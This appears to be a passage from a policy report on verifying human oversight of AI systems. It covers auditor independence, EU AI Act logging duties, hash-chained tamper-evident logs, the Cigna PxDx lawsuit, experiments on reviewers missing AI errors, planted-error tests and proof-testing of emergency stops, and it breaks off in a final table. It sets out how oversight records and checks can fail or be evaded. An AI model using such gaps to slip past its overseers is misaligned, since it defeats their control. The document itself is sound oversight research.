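An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has called this arrangement a possible conflict of interest. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous, who works for the auditor METR, said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the companies will keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

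Saurous's statement is credible because an auditor gains little by admitting to such pressure, but it is not evidence that METR has softened a finding. The pressure also matters beyond the contract because lawmakers ask the same people for facts. METR's president had testified before a Senate subcommittee only weeks earlier (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

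SB 813 partly addresses the problem. It lets a designated auditor accept payment from the company at market rates but forbids any fee that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a clean report. The ban does little to reduce the pressure Saurous described, which comes from the hope of further work. An auditor paid a flat fee can still expect to lose its next contract if it embarrasses the client.

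Licensing would give auditors some reason not to be lenient, because the November proposals would let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. An auditor would then have to weigh losing one client against losing its whole business. This would work only if the agency could recognise a lenient audit. Unredacted findings would help, but New York's experience suggests that the agency would also need competent staff to repeat some of the checks.

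State officials could address this more directly by deciding which auditor assesses which company. The company could then no longer reward a friendly auditor with more work or drop a critical one. The experts recommended only that California consider this. With so few qualified groups, officials might have little choice at first, and the same auditor could assess the same developer year after year. Developers might also go on paying their auditors, since the panel wants to fund a public computing programme with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay them.

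Europe already has something close to licensing, since member states designate notified bodies and can withdraw the designation. But under Annex VII the provider normally chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment, so notified bodies also have an incentive to keep their clients happy.

Even if someone else chose and paid the auditor, the company would still control much of what the auditor sees. Two of three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will be less likely to tell an auditor that a shutdown test went badly. The Californian panel proposed extending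 whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. In September it was also considering a proposal in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) to embed independent assessors inside frontier companies, where they would depend less on prepared documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to admit such assessors, but have not settled who will fund them, what they may see and to whom they will report.

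## Logs and documentation as proof of oversight

Auditors can rarely watch an overseer at work, so they depend on records. An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system and its overseers did, and when. The AI Act requires two kinds of records that can contribute to an audit trail: technical documentation, which the provider writes before the sale, and logs, which the system generates while it runs. Both cover the system much better than they cover the person overseeing it.

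### What the Act requires

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires the documentation to include test logs, signed test reports, and an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. An auditor of the hospital's nurse-ranking tool can learn from the documentation how the firm intended the "pause" command to work, but not whether a recruiter ever used it.

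Article 12 deals with the system in use. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

For most systems, the article does not list the events that must be logged. For a recruiting tool, a log of every ranking, with the time and software version, would serve all three purposes to some extent. The article does not specify whether the log must also show that a recruiter opened an application and disagreed with the tool.

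Article 12(3) is more specific, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a station with a police watchlist. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item supports Article 14(5), which normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for hiring, credit or education. Even for biometric systems, two names in a log don't show that both people compared the faces.

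The retention periods also favour design records over records of use:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Logs (Article 19) | Provider, if it controls them | Six months |
| Logs (Article 26(6)) | Deployer, if it controls them | Six months |

Logs must also be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. Other laws can set different periods. If the hospital rejects an applicant in January, the applicant might not learn until September that the tool had misread foreign diplomas. By then the record of the rejection might be gone, though the firm could still produce its test report on the pause command.

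The firm and the hospital may also each hold only part of the records. If the firm runs the tool on its own servers, the hospital may have only the records its contract entitles it to. A recruiter might reverse a rejection in the hospital's personnel software, and the AI system would not record the change. An auditor would then have to obtain both sets of records and match them for each applicant.

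### What the logging standards add

Two draft standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN sent the draft out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, though the Luxembourg status list still showed it as in development that July. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

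Under the draft, the provider should choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and the hazards the provider has identified. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, this could take far longer than six months.

The draft also defines an "event" broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. A provider could therefore log that nobody carried out a review or responded to a warning. Such entries would be valuable because an overseer's failure to act often leaves no other trace.

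The draft defines traceability more narrowly. For Article 12, the logs must allow an authority or provider to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A hiring tool could pass that check even if the recruiter approved every recommendation without reading it. The draft has a clause on events that help deployers monitor a system, and overrides would fit there. But its only clause on the people involved in review is in the part on remote biometric identification. Someone could use the enquiry to request similar records for hiring tools, though the October 2025 shortcut would allow CEN-CENELEC to defer that request to the next version.

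The other draft, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems of any kind. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, and explains that the international committee supplies the technical specification and the European committee connects it to the Act. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a document whose content forms part of its requirements, so a provider will probably need both.

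### The records an auditor would need

To judge whether a person oversaw a decision, an auditor needs answers to five questions. The table uses the hiring tool as an example.

| Question | What to record | What a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewer see? | The recommendation, the software version and the parts of the application the reviewer opened | The recruiter saw only a name and a score |
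| How long did they look? | When the reviewer opened the case and decided it, and whether they approved it in a batch | One click approved fifty rejections |
| What did they decide? | The reviewer's decision beside the system's recommendation | The recruiter never disagreed with the tool |
| Why? | A short reason that refers to something in the application | The recruiter agreed out of habit |
| Did the decision take effect? | The final status in whichever system carries it out | The rejection letter went out despite the override |

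The last answer is easy to miss because the evidence is usually outside the AI system, in this case on the hospital's mail server. The same applies to the pause command, so a useful record would show when the recruiter issued it, when the ranking stopped, and whether the mail system sent any letters after that.

Honest reasons are the hardest item to collect. If the software requires a reason for every case, a busy recruiter will soon pick the first entry in the menu. If it requires one only for overrides, agreeing with the tool becomes quicker, which adds to any automation bias. As a compromise, the software could ask for a written reason in a random share of cases, whether or not the recruiter agrees with the tool.

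Keeping such detailed records also puts the reviewers under close surveillance. A hospital would have to consider data protection and employment law before logging every page a recruiter opened, and might reasonably decide to collect less than an auditor would like.

### Why an override rate proves little

Review time (how long a person spends on a case) and the override rate (the share of the system's recommendations that the person changes) are easy to calculate from these records. Neither measures whether the final decisions are right. To find that out, someone has to re-check a random sample of them.

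Suppose four hospitals use the hiring tool, and a recruiter at each one reviews 1,000 recommended rejections. A panel of experienced nurses re-checks 200 of those cases per hospital. The panel doesn't see the tool's recommendation or the recruiter's decision, since either might sway them. The figures are invented, and for simplicity each sample is exactly representative of the full 1,000.

| Hospital | Median review time | Override rate | Wrong final decisions in the sample |
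|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 seconds | 2% | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| B | 40 seconds | 2% | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| C | 75 seconds | 12% | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| D | 75 seconds | 12% | 24 of 200 (12%) |

A manager who looked only at the middle two columns could not tell A from B, or C from D.

At Hospital A, the tool wrongly rejected 20 of the 1,000 applicants. The recruiter reversed 15 of those rejections but also overrode 5 correct ones, which left 10 wrong decisions. Hospital B had many applicants with foreign diplomas, and the tool wrongly rejected 120 people. The recruiter there also reversed 15 wrong rejections and overrode 5 correct ones, which left 110 wrong decisions. The override rate was low at A because the tool made few errors, and at B because the recruiter missed most of the tool's errors.

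The tool made 120 mistakes at hospital C as well, but the recruiter corrected 110 of them and introduced only 10 new ones. At hospital D, the tool made 20 mistakes. The recruiter corrected 10 of them but also overrode 110 correct rejections, perhaps because of a private rule about which nursing schools to trust. That left 120 wrong decisions, so hospital D would have made fewer mistakes without human review.

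The auditor can assess the reviewer separately from the tool by comparing the panel's verdict with both the tool's recommendation and the final decision. On this measure, the recruiter at A caught 75% of the tool's mistakes and the one at B caught 12.5%. This works only if the log keeps the original recommendation. If the software overwrites it with the recruiter's change, nobody can tell later whether the tool or the recruiter made the mistake.

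A sample of 200 also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. With 22 errors, the true rate at B could plausibly be between about 7% and 16%. At A, with 2 errors, it is probably below 4%. The sample is large enough to distinguish A from B, but not A from C. In some fields, the experts on the panel will disagree about what the right decision was.

The review time recorded in a log is more informative when it is very short. A recruiter who spends two seconds on a ten-page application has not read it. A long review time is weaker evidence that the recruiter did read it, because the window may have been left open while the recruiter did something else. If managers set a minimum of thirty seconds, recruiters may just leave applications open for longer without reading them.

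### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna has been in court since 2023 over how long its doctors spent on each case. In March of that year, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular diagnoses. When a claim did not match the list, the software flagged it for denial, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches.

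Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that fifty denials took about ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna's records measured review time, and an average over batches cannot show how long a doctor looked at any one claim. A short review also doesn't prove that a denial was wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind PxDx, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

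Appeals would not have revealed the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary. His case shows that the process could wrongly deny a claim, but only re-checking decisions at random could have shown how often it did.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as the insurance plans and California law required. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument. It held that the plans did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request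 could not even oversee the algorithm. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so it made no finding about how the doctors worked. It also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits.

In another part of the order, three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters were associated with their claims. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence, and the court accepted Cigna's account. Outsiders will often face this difficulty, because the company usually holds any evidence that its records are incomplete.

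Cigna (2025) has since denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed that May, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. A log of what each doctor opened, and for how long, could largely settle that disagreement.

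On 30 October 2026, Cigna plan members asked a California federal court to approve a class of three million people in a suit over automated denials, apparently the same case (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

One plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, said he learned of PxDx only from ProPublica's article. Cigna said it had denied his claim in February 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit. The AI Act doesn't apply to that dispute, but logs kept only for its six-month minimum would have been gone long before he knew to ask for them.

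### How chained hashes protect a log

A company that expects a lawsuit has a motive to alter its records. Article 12 does not mention protection against tampering, though prEN 18229-1 has a clause on protecting logs. One common protection uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same record always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same hash.

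For the hiring tool, the technique would work like this:

1. The software writes the first entry, for example that recruiter 7 confirmed the rejection of applicant 381 at 10:02:14. It calculates a hash of that entry, *h*₁.
2. It writes the second entry, joins *h*₁ to it, and hashes the two together to get *h*₂.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so that *hₙ* = *H*(entry *n*, *hₙ*₋₁), where *H* is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it.
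4. Every evening, the software sends the latest hash to somebody outside the hospital's and the firm's control, who stores it with the date.
5. An auditor later recalculates the chain from the entries and compares the result with the stored hash.

If someone changes "confirmed" to "overrode" in the first entry, *h*₁ and every hash after it will change. Deleting or inserting an entry has the same effect. Without the outside copy, anyone who controlled the whole log could change an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. Even with a deposit every evening, they can still do this to the current day's entries. When the company deletes old logs at the end of the retention period, the auditor can start from the hash deposited at the point where the deleted logs end.

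A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the entries since the deposit, but not that the entries were true. If a recruiter approves fifty rejections with one click and the software marks each one "reviewed", the chain will preserve fifty misleading entries. If two recruiters share a login, the chain will also preserve entries under the wrong name. In Cigna's case, an intact chain could have shown that the doctors' sign-offs were authentic, but it would not have resolved the dispute about what the doctors had looked at.

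The chain also cannot reveal events that the software never recorded. If someone switches logging off on Friday evening and restarts it on Monday morning, Monday's first entry links to Friday's last and every hash matches. The software can make such a gap visible by writing an entry every minute, even when nothing happens.

Auditors can also compare the log with records from another system. If the hospital's mail server sent 1,000 rejection letters and the log contains only 940 reviews, the hospital has to explain the other 60. Even if the hospital controls both systems, it would have to falsify both consistently to hide the gap, and the applicants would still have their letters.

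## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

A log can show that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not whether the recruiter would have noticed a wrong one. Researchers test this by giving participants AI output that contains known mistakes and counting how many the participants catch.

### What the experiments measure

In the basic design, participants see a case together with an AI recommendation and decide whether to accept it. The researchers know the right answer to every case. Often the "AI" is only a script, so the researchers also control which recommendations are wrong. They can vary the screen, the training or the pay between groups and compare the results.

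The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that people reject or correct. It means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Researchers also need the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that people wrongly overturn. They can also compare the human-AI pair with the person alone and the AI alone.

The two rates can be combined. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of yes-or-no decisions, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, and the reviewer overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is then

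*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

A reviewer who catches 62% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs would cut a 10% error rate to 5.6%. If the AI were wrong in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer would raise the error rate to 2.7%, because there would be far more correct outputs to overturn than errors to catch.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that paired a person with an AI. On average, the pairs did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. Pairing tended to reduce performance in decision-making and improve it in creating content. The pairs outperformed both the person and the AI mainly when the person alone was better than the AI, which is discouraging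 for anyone supervising a system more capable than themselves.

Oversight doesn't always have to pass that test, though. A hospital might accept a few more minor errors if its reviewers prevented the serious ones.

### How many errors people miss

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion* recounts one of the clearest measurements of it, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

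When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of these cases wrong.

Programmers show a similar weakness with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a less apparent requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

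Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A signed statement that the reviewer was satisfied would therefore have been poor evidence that the code worked. Participants more skilled in Python did better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Success rates also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

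Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked more closely at which errors people miss. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. In fact the researchers had prepared the figures, and of the seven tables that counted towards the results, four came with a wrong one. Workers caught:

- 82% of errors such as two confused digits;
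- about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category;
- 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules printed on the screen.

These rates come from a few tables, so the difficulty of a particular table may explain part of the gap. Still, a recruiter may well spot a misspelt name but miss that the tool has misunderstood a foreign diploma.

### The Commission's experiment on discriminatory advice

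The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human oversight of AI in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

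The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The researchers used those results to train a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and a "generic" AI, which used both. The generic AI favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers assigned 474 professionals to the fair AI, 477 to the generic one and 460 to work without AI. They told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

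The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias. The professionals often ignored the advice, and even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this reluctance to rely on an algorithm "algorithm aversion". People overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and the generic AI's bias still affected the final choices. An inspector might therefore have mistaken the professionals' frequent disagreement with the AI for effective oversight.

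The experiment could not measure how often participants caught errors, because the researchers did not label individual recommendations as right or wrong. It also did not pay anyone to prevent discrimination. Professionals earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Real recruiters can face a similar conflict between incentives and fairness, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

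### What improves the catch rate

Changing what people see before they decide can help them catch errors. In one of their experiments, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and access to GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall, presumably because it also led some people away from correct answers.

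Other interface changes are also meant to make people think before they accept an answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance on AI.

Hiding the AI's answer from overseers may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which human judgement was especially needed, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's answers made people more accurate where it was right but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people worked on parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers. Baum and Laux argue that two people with the same power to veto a decision may differ in whether they form their judgement independently or through the machine. A recruiter, for example, could assess each application before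 seeing an AI tool's ranking, though this would take much of the time the tool is meant to save.

The effect of feedback is less certain. Dissanayake and colleagues showed their programmers how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every participant received the feedback, so practice alone may explain some or all of the gain. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

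Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a bonus, although it was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10% of workers. Requiring workers to correct any figure they rejected made them accept more wrong figures but overturn fewer correct ones. Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than enthusiasts, so a provider could improve its test results just by choosing sceptical participants.

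Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that this omission may encourage providers to design systems whose overseers overturn too many correct outputs. The paper adds that overturning too many may still fit the purpose of oversight better than letting errors through. Wrongly overturning a tool's recommendation to reject a nurse might only lead to an extra interview, but wrongly overturning software that flags a patient as urgent might make that patient wait too long for treatment.

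### Ben Green's argument against oversight policies

In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, used evidence of this kind to criticise laws that require human oversight of government algorithms. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments respond to concerns about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it.
2. This protects the public only if overseers can recognise bad recommendations and correct them, and the evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably.
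3. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools whose flaws might otherwise have stopped them.
4. When a tool causes harm, the blame can fall on the frontline overseer, while the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility.

Green concluded that such policies legitimise flawed tools without providing the promised protection. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm.

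The experiments support Green's second step as a warning, but not as a general rule. In Beck and colleagues' study, people caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. The Parliament Magazine piece gives examples of oversight that worked, including British child welfare professionals who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief written during the debates on the Act, proposed using human monitors only where their efficacy "is proven for a given case". This proposal accepts much of Green's criticism but sets a condition that some systems could meet.

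Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI* by redefining oversight. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At a minimum, a person can take over when the AI fails. More demanding forms require the person to detect errors, or to rely on the AI selectively enough that the pair outperforms either alone. They also describe oversight as divided among several people. For example, a radiologist may correct one report while developers monitor the system's performance over months. Experiments on a lone reviewer can therefore underestimate what an organisation would catch, provided that its other checks exist and work.

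This answers Green's second step better than his third. An agency can adopt the new definition and still never measure the harm its overseers prevent, and the requirement would then keep reassuring the public without evidence. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control. Green's third step is a claim about how agencies behave, so laboratory experiments on reviewers cannot test it. A regulator could weaken that step of his argument by asking for a measured catch rate before accepting the overseer as a safeguard.

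### Planting errors in live work

Airport security offers a model for measuring whether human overseers catch errors. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray picture of a real bag during an ordinary shift. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets it through, the software records a miss.

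The AI Act does not require anything similar, but the hospital with the nurse-ranking tool could do it. Experienced nurses would write fictional applications that clearly deserve an interview, and the software would mix them into the normal queue with a recommendation to reject. Recruiters would decide as usual. Before a decision took effect, the software would remove the fictional applicant and record the result. Because the applicants are fictional, no real person would lose a job if a recruiter missed a planted error.

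Suppose the hospital plants 100 errors and its recruiters catch 62, for an estimated catch rate of 62%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance between tests of this size, is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 72%.

If a regulator required a catch rate of 50%, the result would be fairly good evidence that the hospital met it. If the regulator required 70%, the hospital would have fallen short in the test, but its true catch rate could still be slightly above 70%. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 360 planted errors. The regulator and the hospital should therefore agree on the pass mark and the number of planted errors before the test.

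The interval reflects only chance, and the choice of errors can affect the score more. Suppose 50 of the planted errors were easy, such as a wrong graduation year, and 50 were hard, such as a misunderstood foreign diploma. The recruiters caught 47 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones, for a score of 62%. With 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, the same recruiters would have scored about 81%. A hospital that chose its own mix could pass without improving anything, so an inspector should see the results for each type and compare the planted errors with mistakes the tool has made.

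Recruiters may also differ in how many errors they catch. If four recruiters each received 25 planted errors and caught 24, 17, 14 and 7, the average would still be 62%. But an applicant whose file went to the last recruiter would have much less protection, and the simple interval would understate the uncertainty about a newly hired recruiter's catch rate.

Planted errors do not measure false overrides, so the hospital would still need a panel of experts to re-check a random sample of ordinary cases.

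### Workload, rare errors and people who know they are being tested

Laboratory studies usually give people one task and a quiet place to do it, whereas a hospital recruiter may have two hundred applications to get through, phone calls to answer and a manager who wants the vacancy filled by Friday. Researchers can capture some of this pressure by planting errors in live work, but only if they also do so during busy weeks.

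Errors are also unusually common in the experiments. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions after the opening set were wrong, and Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4 failed a quarter of the time. A good hiring tool might make one serious mistake in a thousand cases, and a recruiter who has not seen one for months may stop checking for them. The programming study suggests that attention can fade much faster. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups were small and the tasks differed, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

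Planting errors makes them more frequent. If the tool makes one mistake in a thousand cases and the hospital plants one in fifty, recruiters will see twenty planted errors for every real one. This may keep them alert, which is a good reason to do it, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. A hospital that planted errors only for the two weeks before an inspection would overstate its usual performance.

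Staff who know about a test may also behave differently. The programmers wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate. In a workplace, recruiters might learn to recognise the fictional applications from their style or from an address that doesn't exist. Keeping the programme secret would make this less likely but could damage trust and raise problems under employment law. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that fictional applications are planted all year without revealing when or how often.

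Even a recruiter who catches every planted error has shown only that they can correct individual outputs. They might still reverse fifty wrong rejections in a morning without concluding that the tool has broken down and needs to be paused.

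## Drills and proof tests for emergency stops

A hospital recruiter may check applications every day without ever pausing the hiring tool. Emergency stops at chemical plants and trading firms can likewise go unused for years and then have to work immediately. Both industries test their stops on a schedule, and process engineers have also worked out how much confidence a passed test justifies.

### A fault that nobody notices

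A pipeline in a chemical plant may have a shutdown valve that a controller closes when a sensor detects too much pressure. Otherwise the valve stays open, perhaps for years. If it rusts in place, production carries on as before, and nobody finds out until the pressure rises and the valve doesn't close. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. It is dangerous because it disables the safety function, and undetected because the equipment's automatic self-checks do not reveal it.

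A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal such hidden faults. The longer the plant waits between tests, the more likely it is that the valve has already failed when an emergency comes. Engineers express this as the average probability of failure on demand, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define as the average, usually over the interval between tests, of the probability that the function cannot do its job. A simple formula gives a good approximation:

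1. Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate *λ*. The probability that one has occurred by time *t* after the last test is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is very close to *λt* when *λt* is small.
2. If *τ* is the interval between tests, this probability rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to *λτ* just before the next.
3. The average height of a straight line that starts at zero is half its final height, so the average probability is about *λτ*/2.

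If the valve has 2 failures per million hours and is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), the probability that it fails to close in an emergency is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088, which is roughly one emergency in 114.

Engineers group these probabilities into safety integrity levels, from 1 (the least demanding) to 4. For a function that a plant rarely needs, level 1 covers average probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1, and level 2 covers those between 0.001 and 0.01. The valve therefore reaches level 2 on this measure, although a formal rating also depends on the equipment's design.

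### When the test misses some faults

The formula assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that this means the test reveals every hidden fault and causes no new ones, repairs leave the equipment as good as new, and test conditions are identical to those of a real emergency. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

Suppose the yearly test finds only 80% of the faults. It might show that the valve closes, for example, but not that it leaks when closed. The remaining 20% stay hidden until an emergency or a complete overhaul. If the plant uses the valve for 20 years without an overhaul, the average probability has two parts:

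0.8 × *λ* × (1 year)/2 + 0.2 × *λ* × (20 years)/2 ≈ 0.007 + 0.035 = 0.042

The valve would now fail in about one in 24 emergencies. It has dropped from level 2 to level 1, even though the plant never skipped a test. The table compares alternatives for the same valve.

| Test | Share of faults found | Average probability of failure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100% | 0.0088 | 2 |
| Yearly | 80% | 0.042 | 1 |
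| Monthly | 80% | 0.036 | 1 |
| Yearly | 95% | 0.017 | 1 |

Testing monthly instead of yearly barely reduces the risk, because the monthly test misses the same faults. A yearly test that finds more faults would more than halve the risk. The trade article *Safety* makes the same point, and gives 85 to 95% as the share of faults that a test typically finds in a pressure transmitter.

The faults that tests miss also matter more as the equipment ages. The formula in Control Global's *SIS*, a trade article on testing, implies that with a yearly test and 80% coverage, these faults account for most of the average risk once the valve's service life exceeds four years. The valve's probability of failure would rise from about 0.9% in its first year to about 7% by its twentieth. An inspector who saw twenty passed tests in a row could easily conclude that the risk had fallen.

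### Partial tests

A plant could find more faults by closing the valve completely, but that often means stopping production. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that this is expensive and that every shutdown and restart adds some risk. Many plants therefore use partial stroke tests, which move the valve perhaps 15 or 20% of the way towards closed to check whether it is stuck without disturbing production.

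If a monthly partial test found 60% of the hidden faults and a yearly full test found all of them, the average probability of failure would fall from 0.0088 to about 0.0039. If the plant instead ran the full test only every two years, the probability would be about 0.0075, still slightly lower than before, with half as many shutdowns. Rausand and Lundteigen describe both strategies, the first to improve safety and the second to save money. An inspector who sees a new programme of monthly partial tests should therefore ask whether the plant has cut back on full tests.

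How much the partial test covers also depends on how the plant carries it out. If a separate device moves the valve, for example, the test may not exercise the controller that would have to close the valve in an emergency.

### What a test of the pause command leaves out

These figures do not transfer directly to AI. The formula assumes that faults appear at random and at a steady rate, which is reasonable for rust and wear. Software faults often come from a change, such as an update or a new permission setting, so a test after each change may be more useful than one on a fixed date. Valve engineers also have handbooks of past failures, but the provider of a hiring tool would probably have no comparable data about its pause command.

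The idea of coverage (the share of faults that a test finds) is still useful. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate it by listing the ways in which a function can fail, estimating how common each is, and judging how likely the test is to reveal it. For the pause command in the hospital's hiring tool, the provider might write down these invented figures:

| Fault | Share of all faults | Would the test reveal it? |
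|---|---|---|
| The command does not stop the ranking | 30% | Yes |
| Rejection letters already in the queue still go out | 40% | No, because the test server has no mail system |
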